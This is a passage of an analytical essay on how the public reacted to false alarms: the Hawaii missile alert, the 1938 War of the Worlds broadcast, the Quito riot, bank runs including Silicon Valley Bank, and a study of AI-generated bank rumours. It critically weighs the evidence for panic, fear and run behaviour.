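For *'Death was not in the agenda for the day'*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) recruited volunteers through social media and email and asked them what they had felt and done, using fixed-answer and open questions. Most respondents did not seek shelter immediately, according to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the study. They looked at news sites and social media and watched what other people were doing. Sixteen percent had seen and shared Tulsi Gabbard's 8:19 tweet announcing that the alarm was false. Gabbard was then a member of Congress from Hawaii.

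A survey of volunteers is a weak basis for estimating percentages. People who answer a survey they found on social media are probably more likely than their neighbours to have checked social media during the alert, so the study may overestimate that kind of milling. It could also have missed people who found the morning too upsetting or too dull to revisit.

Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, took a more favourable view, concluding from statements that 207 people had given to the media that most had reacted appropriately. About two-thirds (136) had taken some protective action. Only 16 said they had done nothing, seven of them because they thought nothing could be done. An estimated 64 may not have tried to verify the alert.

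Their definition of protective action is broad, however, and includes calling or texting other people and packing emergency items. Forty-three people tried to shelter in the building they were in, 15 tried to leave for shelter elsewhere and 12 came in from an open space. If nobody appears in two of those groups, that makes 70 people, or a third of the sample. The true share could be higher, because reporters did not ask everyone the same questions and some people may have sheltered without mentioning it. It could also be lower, because reporters are more likely to quote people who took shelter than people who did nothing.

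Researchers from the University of Delaware avoided some of these problems by interviewing people in Hawaii. Jennifer Trivedi arrived two days after the alert, and the team eventually spoke to more than 80 residents and tourists, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers find less panic than expected after Hawaii missile alert*. Many had been frightened, but the most common reaction during the alert was confusion. People did not know where to shelter, whether public shelters existed or whether to fetch their children. Trivedi was somewhat surprised at how calm they had been and reported that "almost no one used the word panic."

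None of these samples is random, and they give different figures for how many people acted. But the Georgia and Delaware findings are consistent with each other, and even in the more favourable count, a large share of people did not reach shelter, as far as anyone knows. If the missile had been real, the people who hesitated would have been in more danger from the delay than from a stampede.

### What the tweets show

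Tweets have an advantage over interviews because people wrote them at the time. In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Murthy, Krishna and colleagues searched for tweets from that morning containing words such as "ballistic", "shelter" and "alarm". They found 127,125. After removing retweets and quote tweets, they had 14,530, of which 5,880 came from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. They then read the tweets and grouped them by theme.

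Before the correction, people tried to take in the news, passed it on, asked whether it was true and expressed fear. One wrote, "I love you all", and said they were scared. After the correction, people continued to express fear and share information, but they also began to express anger at the people responsible, distrust of the authorities and frustration at not knowing what to do. One person described running around a hotel room with a friend because neither knew how to shelter from a missile.

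This closely fits the steps from warning to action, but it can't show how common each reaction was, because Murthy and colleagues reported themes without saying how many tweets belonged to each. They also searched by keyword rather than location, so they could have included tweets from people outside Hawaii. In one of their published examples, the writer asks readers to imagine waking up to such an alert, and so seems not to have received it.

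In a much larger study, the psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed 1.2 million tweets posted from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it (UC Irvine, 2019). The tweets came from 14,830 people, chosen because they followed the Twitter accounts of Hawaiian organisations such as local governments and radio stations. A program counted how many tweets contained words from a standard list of anxiety terms, such as "afraid" and "worried".

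Warren (2019) reports in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* that about 3 percent of each day's tweets contained a word expressing anxiety in the weeks before the alert, compared with about 8 percent on the day itself. Expressed anxiety rose by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes during the 38 minutes between the alert and the correction. It then fell gradually and took about two days to level out.

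The response varied with how anxious people's tweets had been before the alert. People whose earlier tweets had contained no anxiety words took 41 hours to settle, and even then they used more of these words than before. Those with a moderate level took 23 hours. A small group who had been the most anxious used fewer anxiety words after the alert than before it. Jones and Silver suggest that the scare may have put their other worries in perspective. Another possible reason is that people with unusually high scores in one period tend to score closer to average in the next, whatever happens in between.

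Jones and Silver followed the same people over time, which makes their study stronger than a survey that relies on memory. Their measure is weaker, because Twitter users are not typical of the population and research on language suggests that emotional words are an unreliable guide to how someone feels. A person who joked on Sunday about how scared everybody had been would have added to the count of emotional words. The most natural reading of the data is still a smaller rise in real anxiety, lasting a day or two. That is evidence of fear, but it doesn't show whether people pushed past each other to reach a basement.

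### Fear, and very little panic

Officials used the word "panic" before researchers had published anything about the alert. Twelve days after it, Fowlkes (2018), in *This is Not a Drill*, told a Senate committee that the alert had caused "widespread panic", and McGinnis repeated the phrase in April. Hara also wrote that the agency had "confused, panicked, and angered the public". By contrast, the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* describes confusion, fear and uncertainty.

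The Christian Science Monitor's story refers to a "doomsday panic" and then describes parents huddling with their children in bathtubs, students running across a campus to get indoors, and drivers leaving their cars on a highway to shelter in a tunnel. The state advised people to get into a substantial building at once. Apart from leaving cars where they could have blocked someone else's way, these people did roughly what the authorities wanted. In Gissing and Avci's sample, 21 people described themselves as panicked, 51 as fearful and 13 as calm, though "panicked" may describe only a feeling, as it did for the survivor at Little Rock.

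The best evidence for panic comes from Ling and Oppegaard, who found that frantic driving was common and concluded that, to some degree, people had set aside their obligations to society at large in favour of those closest to them. Colleen Hanabusa, another member of Congress, said that her husband had seen cars on a freeway near Honolulu going at up to 100 miles an hour. Driving like that endangers strangers and breaks the law, so it counts as panic here. Her account is second-hand, and the mayor of Honolulu said that there had been no major emergencies during the alert. Some people probably did panic on the roads, but they did little recorded harm.

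Most of the known harm from the false alert would have occurred without panic. One man had a heart attack, which he survived, minutes after saying what he thought was his last goodbye to his children. His fear was reasonable, and he endangered nobody. The lingering anxiety, jammed emergency lines and loss of trust did not require panic either.

Hawaii was also an easy test for the view that panic is rare. The alert came early on a Saturday, when few people were in the enclosed spaces where panic flight usually happens. In Gissing and Avci's sample, 88 people mentioned being at home or in a hotel, compared with 30 who were at work, in a car, at the beach or in the sea. Nobody knew where the missile would land, so there was no obvious direction to run.

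### False alarms and later trust

Fowlkes compared the alert to a cry of "wolf" that had damaged the credibility of future warnings, and Hara wrote that it had "severely degraded" the public's trust. Some residents agreed, including one who told the Associated Press that he would "think twice before acting on any future advisory". UC Irvine reports that after the alert, some Twitter users did not know whether to believe even the corrections, although others had shared them about 35,000 times.

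DeYoung is more optimistic. She points out that false alarms do not usually lead people to ignore the next warning, according to disaster research generally. Her respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning, a distinction the officials did not make. Hawaii has experience of tsunamis, and people can check a tsunami warning against other signs. The false alarm may therefore have mainly damaged trust in missile alerts. But some respondents doubted that their local government could handle another emergency of any kind.

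A false alarm can even leave people better prepared. Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues (2019), in *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert*, surveyed 209 adults on Oahu in the weeks after the event. Those whom the alert had made more anxious were more likely to draw up and practise an emergency plan afterwards. However, the study used a convenience sample that was 71 percent women, and anxious people may be more likely to plan anyway. All of this evidence is also self-reported, and what people said while they were still angry is a poor predictor of how they would respond to a second missile alert.

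### A false alert sent on purpose

A mistaken alert only partly shows how people would respond to a malicious one, whether or not AI is involved. The Hawaii message told people to get indoors, which is one of the safer instructions to give a frightened population. A hostile sender could order them onto the roads. On February 1, 2005, an erroneous emergency broadcast called for the immediate evacuation of all of Connecticut. Residents stayed where they were, and the most common response was to change the channel or look for confirmation elsewhere. These two cases suggest that a bare official message, even on a genuine government channel, does not easily prompt a whole state to act. They offer much less reassurance about a message aimed at a packed stadium, where the conditions for panic flight could be present.

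An attacker would also try to prevent the correction. In Hawaii, all the authorities wanted to correct the false alarm, but they still took 13 minutes to do so on social media and 38 minutes on the alert system. Three days later, the Japanese broadcaster NHK mistakenly reported a North Korean launch. It corrected the report within five minutes and caused much less alarm, though its alert had also reached fewer people. If someone had been sending forged denials and confirmations at the same time, the public would have had no simple way to tell which messages were official.

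Repeated false alerts would probably make people more likely to do nothing. Hawaii offers little direct evidence of this, because it had only one false alert, followed by an apology, the dismissal of an employee and new safeguards. But if several false missile alerts arrived in a month, people would have good reason to wait for proof before acting. If a true warning then looked like the others, people could die while waiting, without panic at any stage.

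Convincing fake video would have a larger effect. Much of the doubt in Hawaii came from the absence of the sirens and constant news coverage that people expected in a real attack. The National Academies review finds that people are more likely to act when they can see signs of the hazard and when others around them are acting. Fabricated footage of an explosion in Honolulu harbour would have given such a sign to people looking for confirmation, so more of them would have believed the alert, and believed it sooner.

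People in Hawaii who believed the alert mostly hid, gathered their families or called them, so better evidence might have sent more people indoors rather than causing a stampede. However, footage would also show where the danger was, which the Hawaii alert never did, and people who thought they knew the location could try to flee it. If a forger kept the deception going for days, it would also matter whether people went to work and how much food they bought, which we can't predict from a 38-minute alert on a Saturday morning.

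## How a report of panic is made: the 1938 War of the Worlds broadcast

Officials quickly called the reaction to the Hawaii alert a panic. American newspapers were even faster in 1938, reporting overnight that a radio play about Martians had terrified the country. Their story became a textbook example of false news causing mass panic, so it is an obvious precedent for any scenario in which the public panics over a faked emergency.

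### The broadcast and the headlines

At 8 p.m. on Sunday, October 30, 1938, the CBS radio network broadcast an adaptation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* by the 23-year-old Orson Welles and his theatre company. The first part imitated a programme of dance music that announcers kept interrupting with bulletins. In the bulletins, creatures climbed out of a meteor on a farm at Grovers Mill, New Jersey, and burned the onlookers, a reporter at the scene went silent mid-description, and poison gas drifted over New York. The script named real towns and roads, and the actor who played the Secretary of the Interior imitated President Roosevelt's voice. Americans had heard many real bulletins interrupt programmes a few weeks earlier, when Europe seemed about to go to war over Czechoslovakia.

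The historian A. Brad Schwartz argues in Smithsonian magazine's *The Infamous "War of the Worlds" Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke* that nobody in the company expected to fool anyone. They thought the script was dull and made the bulletins more realistic to save it. Their rewriting also delayed the station break, so people who missed the opening had to wait almost 40 minutes to hear that the story was fiction. According to Brewminate, 40 to 50 percent of listeners tuned in late.

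The next day's New York Times ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact", and the San Francisco Chronicle ran "US Terrorized By Radio's 'Men From Mars'". The Times story, which appears in The Old Radio Times' *75th War of the Worlds Anniversary issue* (2013), describes a "wave of mass hysteria" among thousands of listeners. It reported that more than 20 families in a single Newark block had rushed outside with wet cloths over their faces, that a Newark hospital had treated 15 people for shock, and that the newspaper itself had received 875 phone calls.

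### Where the 1.2 million came from

Cantril (1940), in *The Invasion from Mars*, gave the story its numbers. Hadley Cantril was a Princeton psychologist, and his book became a classic of research on the mass media. The media historian Michael Socolow took the estimates apart in a 2008 article, reprinted in Serendip Studio's *Notes Towards Day 27 (Tues, Apr. 24)*. Cantril relied on a national poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, in which 12 percent of respondents said they had heard it. That would have meant almost 12 million listeners, and Cantril settled on 6 million as a conservative figure. In the same poll, 28 percent of listeners said they had taken the play for news, and about 70 percent of those had been frightened or disturbed. The rest is multiplication:

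- 6 million × 0.28 ≈ 1.7 million people who believed it
- 1.7 million × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 million people who were frightened or disturbed

By the time of the poll, people had been reading about the broadcast for weeks. Cantril admitted that some might have heard so much about it that they reported hearing the play itself. He also thought that others had been too ashamed to say they were frightened, so he treated his figure as a minimum.

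A survey taken on the night of the broadcast suggests a much smaller audience. Jefferson Pooley and Socolow report in Slate (2013) that the ratings company C. E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households and asked what they were listening to. Only 2 percent named the play or something else that indicated CBS. Most of the rest of the radio audience was probably listening to the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen on another network, and some CBS stations, including Boston's, did not carry Welles's programme. Socolow had written in 2008 that Hooper did not rate the programme because it had no sponsor. Both statements could be true if Hooper recorded the answers without issuing a regular rating.

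Two percent of a population of about 130 million is 2.6 million people. If Cantril's percentages held for them, about half a million were frightened. But those percentages look too high. Two percent of 5,000 households is 100. If 28 percent of listeners had believed the bulletins, about 28 of those households should have said they were listening to the news, but none did. This check is crude, because Hooper may have reached some homes before the bulletins became alarming, and frightened people may have been too busy to answer the phone. Hooper also missed homes without telephones, which was Cantril's reason for preferring the poll. Still, hundreds of thousands of frightened people is a plausible upper range, and a million is hard to defend.

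Cantril's team interviewed 135 people for the stories in the book. The team already knew that more than 100 of them had been upset by the broadcast. All lived in New Jersey, where the Martians had supposedly landed, and the interviewers found them through their own enquiries. Cantril also tried to interview people whom newspapers had identified as frightened, but had almost no success. He acknowledged that his interviewees did not represent the audience. This sample can help explain why some people believed the play, which was much of what Cantril wanted to know, but it can't show how many did.

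The early interviews also make the listeners seem less foolish. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) describes the first 30, which the team conducted in Orange, New Jersey, within days of the broadcast. Only four people had understood that the invaders came from Mars. Four thought of a natural catastrophe, four imagined monstrous animals, and eight thought the Germans were attacking, which was a much more reasonable fear in the autumn of 1938 than a Martian invasion.

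Fear is not the same as panic, so even a perfect count of frightened listeners would not show how many panicked. Cantril grouped "frightened", "disturbed" and "excited" listeners together without defining the terms, and a good thriller can produce all three reactions. The Newark families who put wet cloths over their faces thought gas was coming and took a sensible precaution. The sociologist David Miller searched Cantril's book for people who fled without regard for the consequences and found one, a man who spent $3.25 of his small savings on a ticket out of town. The man then wrote to ask for work shoes because he could no longer afford them. Even if the story is true, he harmed only himself, and Miller suspects it is apocryphal.

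### Did the newspapers invent it?

Pooley and Socolow think that almost nobody was fooled and that the newspapers created the panic. Radio had taken much of the newspapers' advertising during the Depression, and the play gave them a chance to show advertisers and regulators that radio was irresponsible. W. Joseph Campbell, a former reporter who teaches journalism at American University, makes a similar case in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. He found that newspapers claimed thousands or millions of people were terrified but documented very few cases.

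Their best evidence is that investigators could not confirm the reported harm. Cantril's own researchers checked the story about the Newark hospital and found it inaccurate. They also asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record of a patient brought in specifically because of the broadcast. No newspaper reported a suicide that anyone could verify. Ben Gross, the radio editor of the New York Daily News, remembered deserted streets from his taxi ride to CBS as the play was ending, but his paper put the panic on its front page a few hours later.

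Campbell also argues that newspapers would have covered a real panic for weeks, but they dropped this story after a day or two. This argument is weaker, since editors quickly lose interest in a scare once they learn a play caused it. Frank Stanton's recollection that most listeners took the broadcast as a prank also calls for some caution, because he was a CBS executive and the network had good reason to play down how many people listened and how frightened they were.

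Schwartz agrees that there was no nationwide panic but takes the frightened listeners more seriously. For a book on the broadcast, he read almost 2,000 surviving letters to Welles, CBS and the government. Socolow's review of the book, Reason's *Fake News and False Memories*, reports that six of 1,974 letters came from people who said they had fled their homes because of the broadcast, and at least 13 more from people who had been ready to. Far more letters praised the programme than condemned it. "The hysteria existed but it was smaller than people tend to think," Schwartz told Michigan Public (2015). He considers the headlines about a national panic the more serious piece of fake news.

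Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, go further and conclude, partly from Schwartz's research, that fewer than 50 Americans were scared enough to flee outside. This number is not much better supported than Cantril's. Letters come from people who choose to write, and someone who had fled might well have preferred to keep quiet. The 20 families in Newark alone would probably have included more than 50 people. The Times was wrong about the hospital and may have been wrong about the families, but it also reported that the police had sent an ambulance and an emergency squad to the block. The number of people who ran outside was probably in the hundreds or low thousands, and nobody has good evidence for a more exact figure.

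Schwartz also doubts that rivalry with radio was the motive. The Daily Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* (2015) reports his point that newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity, so radio news may have increased people's interest in newspapers. This doesn't fully answer Pooley and Socolow, who were writing about advertising, because a newspaper can gain readers while it loses advertisers. But rivalry explains the editorials better than it explains the news reports. In a November 1 editorial quoted in PBS NewsHour's *The legend of the 'War of the Worlds'* (2013), The New York Times lectured radio on its "adult responsibilities". The reporters who wrote the first stories were on deadline and getting many calls from anxious people. Schwartz thinks the calls convinced many of these reporters that the hysteria was real, so they would probably have written much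 the same stories without any grudge against radio.

### Quito, 1949

A later version of the play did lead to deaths. On the evening of February 12, 1949, Radio Quito in Ecuador interrupted a concert to announce that Martians were advancing on the capital. Actors impersonated a government minister and the mayor, who told women and children to go to the surrounding heights so that the men could fight. The station ran advertisements for an orange drink between bulletins.

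Ecuadorians could remember a recent invasion. Rodrigo-Mendizábal (2021) notes in *Los restos de la memoria* that Peru had invaded in 1941 and that Ecuador had lost territory in the Amazon under the peace treaty. The script, as its director Leonardo Páez later reconstructed it in a novel, mentioned dark hours when the army's ammunition had not fitted its rifles. Páez was trying to clear his name, so the novel is not a neutral source, but listeners could easily have made the comparison with Peru without that line.

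People ran into the streets, some in their nightclothes. The authorities seem to have believed the play too, since police and firefighters set off for the suburb where the Martians had supposedly landed, according to the Miami Herald. The station then stopped the show and explained that it was fiction. This enraged the crowd, which surrounded the building the station shared with the newspaper El Comercio and set it on fire with petrol and burning paper. The Herald-Journal's *Ecuador Mob Kills 6 After Radio Fright* (1949) reported at least six dead and 15 injured, and said that troops had used tanks and tear gas to restore order. Early agency reports quoted in *The War of the Worlds in Ecuador* had put the death toll at 15. A court later acquitted Páez.

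Quito is poor evidence that a fake broadcast can cause a deadly panic, though writers often cite it as proof. Some people may have panicked as they ran, but the accounts contain little about how they treated each other on the way. The deaths came from a riot in which people attacked the station. By then the attackers knew there were no Martians, and they were going after the people they blamed. Under the removal test, all six deaths could still have happened without the panic, because people who had been frightened and then humiliated could have burned down the station without ever pushing past a neighbour. Quito is good evidence that a hoax can kill, and it also shows that a correction can make things worse when it identifies somebody to punish.

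### From phone calls to textbooks

On the night of the American broadcast, local reporters sent in striking incidents, and the Associated Press combined them into a national round-up, often with one sentence per city. The reports included a woman in Indianapolis who ran into a church and screamed that New York had been destroyed, and a man in Pittsburgh who came home to find his wife holding a bottle of poison. Some of these stories may be true, but they don't show what share of listeners panicked. The sociologist William Bainbridge, whom Robert Bartholomew cites in The Old Radio Times, argued that among over a million people, at least a thousand would be driving too fast or behaving wildly on any ordinary night.

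Newspapers across the country printed the same dispatches, so one report could look like many. The New York Times and the Arizona Daily Star's *Hysteria Sweeps Nation When Radio Reports Mythical War* contain an identical sentence about people praying in Birmingham and women weeping in Memphis. The accounts also became more dramatic as they spread. In the Associated Press version, the Pittsburgh husband calmed his wife and then telephoned to find out what was happening. Three days after the broadcast, a New Zealand newspaper's *Sequel to Radio Hoax* (Papers Past) described him snatching the bottle while she struggled to drink from it.

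Telephone calls in parts of New Jersey rose by up to 40 percent, and the city manager of Trenton complained that they had crippled police communications for about three hours, according to Prologue Magazine. This was harmful, since someone with an emergency might not have got through. The jammed lines were not a measure of panic, though they seemed to confirm the anecdotes. In *Halloween's Media Myth*, an interview with Nisbet, Campbell notes that many callers were only milling, or trying to check the news. Others offered to help fight the invaders or called to compliment CBS. Hundreds of doctors and nurses in Newark volunteered to treat the injured.

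The busy lines also made the rumour last longer. New York police could not get through to the radio station and had to send a car to find out what was happening. People who had half understood the play burst into churches and theatres to warn everyone. Those they warned were less able to check the story than radio listeners, who could turn the dial to see whether other stations had the same news.

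Cantril then began his study on the assumption, stated in a letter, that there had been "mass hysteria over a wide area". He found frightened people because he looked for them, and his academic standing made the story respectable. Later writers dropped his qualifications. Time's *Anatomy of a Panic* correctly reported that 1.2 million people were frightened, but then called the panic widespread. In a review on the Orwell Society website, George Orwell wrote that well over a million people had been "in some degree affected by the panic". Princeton Public Library's *The War of the Worlds* now states that 1.2 million "panicked". *Early Radio's Effect as a Mass Medium*, from a Macmillan college textbook, describes a panic "up and down the East Coast" beside a photograph of an elderly Grovers Mill man on guard against the aliens. According to Socolow, in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'*,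 the famous picture of a farmer waiting with a gun was staged for Life magazine.

The story has lasted partly because it is useful. Broadcasters want to convince advertisers of their power over audiences, and regulators want politicians to believe that audiences need protection. Within days of the play, the Associated Press reported that military experts saw it as a lesson in how the public would behave in a real war. Socolow also attributes the story's survival to people's tendency to think others are easier to fool than they are.

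Sceptical accounts of the panic also simplify the figures. PBS NewsHour reported Hooper's 2 percent of telephoned households as 2 percent of the population. Bartholomew, who doubts the scale of the panic, writes that Cantril estimated 1.7 million people heard the play, but that was Cantril's estimate of how many believed it.

### How it could happen now

Fake news bulletins still cause alarm. In 2010, a television station in Georgia presented old footage of Russian troops as a new invasion, which Campbell says caused brief confusion and alarm. Social media have since made it much easier to collect anecdotes. Suppose 10 million people see a forged video of an explosion at a chemical plant, and one in 100,000 does something dramatic enough for a bystander to film. That would produce 100 clips, more than enough to fill a day's news, but no footage of how the other 9,999,900 people reacted.

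The remaining steps would change little. Many people would call emergency lines to ask whether the explosion was real, and a reporter could describe the number of calls as a sign of panic. Researchers might advertise for people affected by the video, and so hear mainly from those it upset most. Somebody would then multiply the researchers' percentages by the 10 million views. A company or government writing a scenario about AI forgeries could later cite the resulting figure in good faith.

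A reader can easily catch most of these mistakes by asking how many people saw the video and did nothing, whether several reports go back to the same source, and whether "panicked" refers to what people felt or what they did. Cantril's researchers needed six weeks to find out that the hospitals had no patients to report. Today a journalist could ask hospitals and ambulance services about patients on the day of the hoax.

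## Bank runs, hoarding and crowded hospitals: harm without irrational behaviour

Even if people seldom panic, their reactions to an emergency can do great harm. People can ruin a bank, drain a region's petrol stations or fill a hospital while each behaves politely and makes choices they could defend. This is the best reply to the argument that panic is a myth, and it is consistent with the disaster research, because people in a run seldom trample or abandon anyone.

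The removal test does not remove runs, so it won't lower the estimate of harm in an AI scenario where a run causes the damage. A critic would have to show that the run is unlikely or that somebody would stop it.

### How a sound bank fails

The standard economic account of bank runs is Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). It shows that the same bank, with the same customers, can either operate normally or suffer a run, and that the run does real economic damage even if nothing else was wrong.

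Suppose 100 depositors have each put £100 into a bank. The bank keeps £3,000 in cash and lends out the other £7,000. If it holds the loans until they fall due, borrowers repay 110 percent, or £7,700. If it has to sell the loans today, buyers will pay only 60 percent, perhaps because they can't quickly tell good loans from bad ones. The bank is sound if depositors don't withdraw early, since it will have £10,700 to cover the £10,000 it owes. Suppose also that moving money is a slight nuisance, so depositors who expect to get their £100 either way leave it in the bank.

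The first 30 people to withdraw get the cash. After that, the bank must sell £166.67 of loans to raise each £100, and so gives up £183.33 in later repayments. If *n* people withdraw, where *n* is between 30 and 72, the amount available later for each person who waits is:

1.1 × (7,000 − 100(*n* − 30) / 0.6) / (100 − *n*)

| People who withdraw | Loans sold | Repayments still to come | Available per person who waits |
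|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £0 | £7,700 | £110.00 |
| 38 | £1,333 | £6,233 | £100.54 |
| 39 | £1,500 | £6,050 | £99.18 |
| 50 | £3,333 | £4,033 | £80.67 |
| 60 | £5,000 | £2,200 | £55.00 |
| 72 | £7,000 | £0 | £0 |

The bank owes each depositor only £100, so those who wait still get all their money if 38 people withdraw. If 39 withdraw, those who wait lose 82 pence each, which is too little to justify a trip to the bank. But each further withdrawal increases their loss, and after 72 the bank has no money left.

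A depositor who expects 20 people to withdraw should wait, but one who expects 80 should hurry, because the first 72 in the queue will get all their money and the rest will get none. This holds even if both know exactly how good the bank's loans are, and the second need not be especially frightened. If all 100 depositors run, 28 of them lose £100 each, and the bank has sold loans worth £7,700 for £4,200. Some of that £3,500 difference is a gain for the buyers. The rest is a loss to the economy if, for example, borrowers have to close a workshop because the bank has called in their loans.

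*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains why customers want banks to operate this way. In its example, 100 people invest $1 each without knowing when they will need it, and 25 turn out to need it early. Each investment is worth $1 if cashed in early and $2 if held. The bank instead offers $1.28 to those who withdraw early and about $1.81 to those who wait. It can afford this because paying the 25 early customers uses up $32, and the remaining $68 doubles to $136, which the other 75 share. People who dislike risk prefer this arrangement because they get more if they need their money early, but it also exposes them to a run. Once depositors expect more than about 56 percent of the others to withdraw, each does better by withdrawing too.

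A small doubt isn't enough to start a run. In Diamond's example, a depositor who expects 27 withdrawals rather than 25 should still wait. Expectations have to change a lot at once, which takes something that nearly everyone sees and believes the others have seen. Diamond says a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly could cause a run "even if many knew that it was inaccurate". Customers who know the story is false may still expect others to act on it. For the same reason, he thinks it makes sense for a bank to have a large lobby, because passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has begun.

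This makes forged news harder to counter. A correction could convince every depositor that the bank is sound and still fail to stop a run, if each doubts that the others believe it.

The model doesn't predict which outcome will happen. In it, any bank that lends out deposits can suffer a run, yet most banks go for decades without one. Runs tend to hit troubled banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups and their investors, had serious problems. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, found in a 2023 review that the bank's assets had grown from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, that it had failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and that it had removed its protection against rising interest rates. When rates rose, the bonds it held lost value.

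On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, compares this run with about 80 others, most of them since 1997, in *Depositor Behaviour and Interest Rate and Liquidity Risks in the Financial System* (2024). In the three fastest runs of March 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank's, depositors withdrew 20 to 30 percent of deposits in a day, two to three times the highest daily figure in the earlier runs for which the Board had data. Silicon Valley Bank would have lost more than 80 percent of its deposits if the withdrawals customers had requested for March 10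 had gone through.

Depositors had good reasons to hurry. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and most of the bank's deposits were above that limit. A start-up with $3 million there and staff to pay on Friday could move the money on Thursday at almost no cost. If it waited, it could miss payroll, even if the bank eventually repaid every dollar.

In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used payments between banks to identify 22 bank runs that month, far more than the number of banks that failed. They found that a relatively small number of large depositors drove the runs. According to the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2024), the highly unusual outflows lasted only two days and stopped on March 14.

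This is strong evidence that a run can destroy a large bank in two days without any panic, but weaker evidence about the general public. The Financial Stability Board found that ordinary retail customers did not appear to play a significant role in the runs of 2022 and 2023, except at Credit Suisse in March 2023. The people who pulled their money out of Silicon Valley Bank mostly ran companies or advised people who did. It is also hard to say how much of the damage the run caused, because the bank's bonds had already lost value before it began.

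### Did Twitter cause it?

Many people blamed social media for the speed of the collapse. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a large collection of tweets. During the run, banks that Twitter users had discussed a lot before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than banks that had attracted less discussion. Heavy Twitter attention to a bank over the previous four hours also predicted a fall in its share price, especially if the bank had weaknesses such as large uninsured deposits.

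The risk of a run depended on the amount of attention, particularly when users retweeted posts widely. Negative tweets did not make the risk worse. This fits Diamond's account well, since depositors who see a widely shared post can infer that others have seen it too, whatever its tone.

The link between tweets and bank share prices doesn't prove that tweets caused withdrawals. Twitter users and investors could both have been reacting to the same bad news, and share prices don't measure withdrawals. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board found no conclusive evidence of a similar effect on deposit outflows around the time of the runs. The 2025 revision of Cookson and colleagues' paper does link Twitter exposure to larger outflows at vulnerable banks, but it measures them over a whole quarter, so it can't show what customers were reading when they withdrew.

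The Board also pointed out that corporate treasurers watch share and bond prices, and that large companies have been able to move money electronically since the late 1970s. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Challenges Social Media Story Behind SVB Collapse* reported that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve had also questioned the social media explanation. Twitter probably helped depositors learn what others were thinking, but a bank with these losses and customers could have failed quickly without it.

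Social media may matter more for ordinary savers, who don't follow bond prices. The Board cites a study of Italian banks in which negative sentiment on Twitter coincided with slower growth in retail deposits, particularly at banks in trouble. Another study covers a run on an Indian bank in 2001, before Twitter existed. Depositors were more likely to withdraw if people in their social network had done so.

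### Bank rumours written by AI

In February 2025, two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, published a study of what would happen if someone used AI to start a bank run. They generated false headlines and posts suggesting that customers' money was unsafe. In one test, they produced 1,000 tweets in under a minute. They then showed samples of the material to people in the UK. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6 percent of the 500 people polled said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing it, and 27.2 percent said they were somewhat likely to.

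They then turned the answers into money. They projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw. The average account held £8,267, so:

405 × £8,267 ≈ £3.3 million

The researchers raised this figure to £10.7 million to allow for people sharing the story. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reported the most quoted result, that every £10 spent on advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits. The researchers based this result on average deposits, social media advertisement prices and estimates of how many people would see the advertisements.

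That figure is very hard to believe. At £8,267 each, £1 million is the savings of about 121 people, so the attacker would be paying roughly 8 pence for each customer who emptied an account, far less than advertisers usually pay to sell a pair of shoes.

The calculation also assumes that people would read an advertisement on their phone as if a researcher had asked them to, but most people scroll past advertisements. If, for illustration, only one person in 100 read the story and 40.5 percent of those readers withdrew everything, 1,000 advertisements would move the savings of four people, or about £33,000. That is 99 percent less than the original estimate, and it still assumes that the readers would do what they said.

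Many of the respondents who said they would move their money wouldn't do it. In a 2006 review of 47 experiments, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran found that a medium-to-large change in people's intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in their behaviour. Moving money also takes more effort than answering a survey. A customer has to have another account, check that it is safer, and perhaps rearrange the rent and salary payments. They would probably also look for confirmation first, as people in Hawaii did after the missile alert. And someone with £8,267 in a British bank was far below the £85,000 that the deposit insurance scheme protected at the time, so most respondents had little to lose by waiting.

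The poll still suggests that many customers would find such a story plausible enough to worry about, and a run can begin with a small minority if others see them leave. The attacker would also choose the moment, and a forged story that would probably fail against a healthy bank on a quiet day might work against a weak regional bank in the week that Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. According to the British study, online manipulation helped to speed up the collapse of First Republic that spring. But First Republic's wealthy customers had just watched a similar bank fail, so it's hard to tell what the manipulation added.

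In its entry on the study, *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), the OECD's incident monitor noted that the news coverage described no actual run caused by AI. Rumours that could prompt withdrawals do circulate, however. In November 2026, The Star's *QuickCheck* (2026) examined a message on WhatsApp and Threads that told Malaysians to take their money out of the bank because of possible cyberattacks. Measuring the effect of such a message would require comparing withdrawals at the affected banks with those in an ordinary week, and only the banks and their regulators have those figures.

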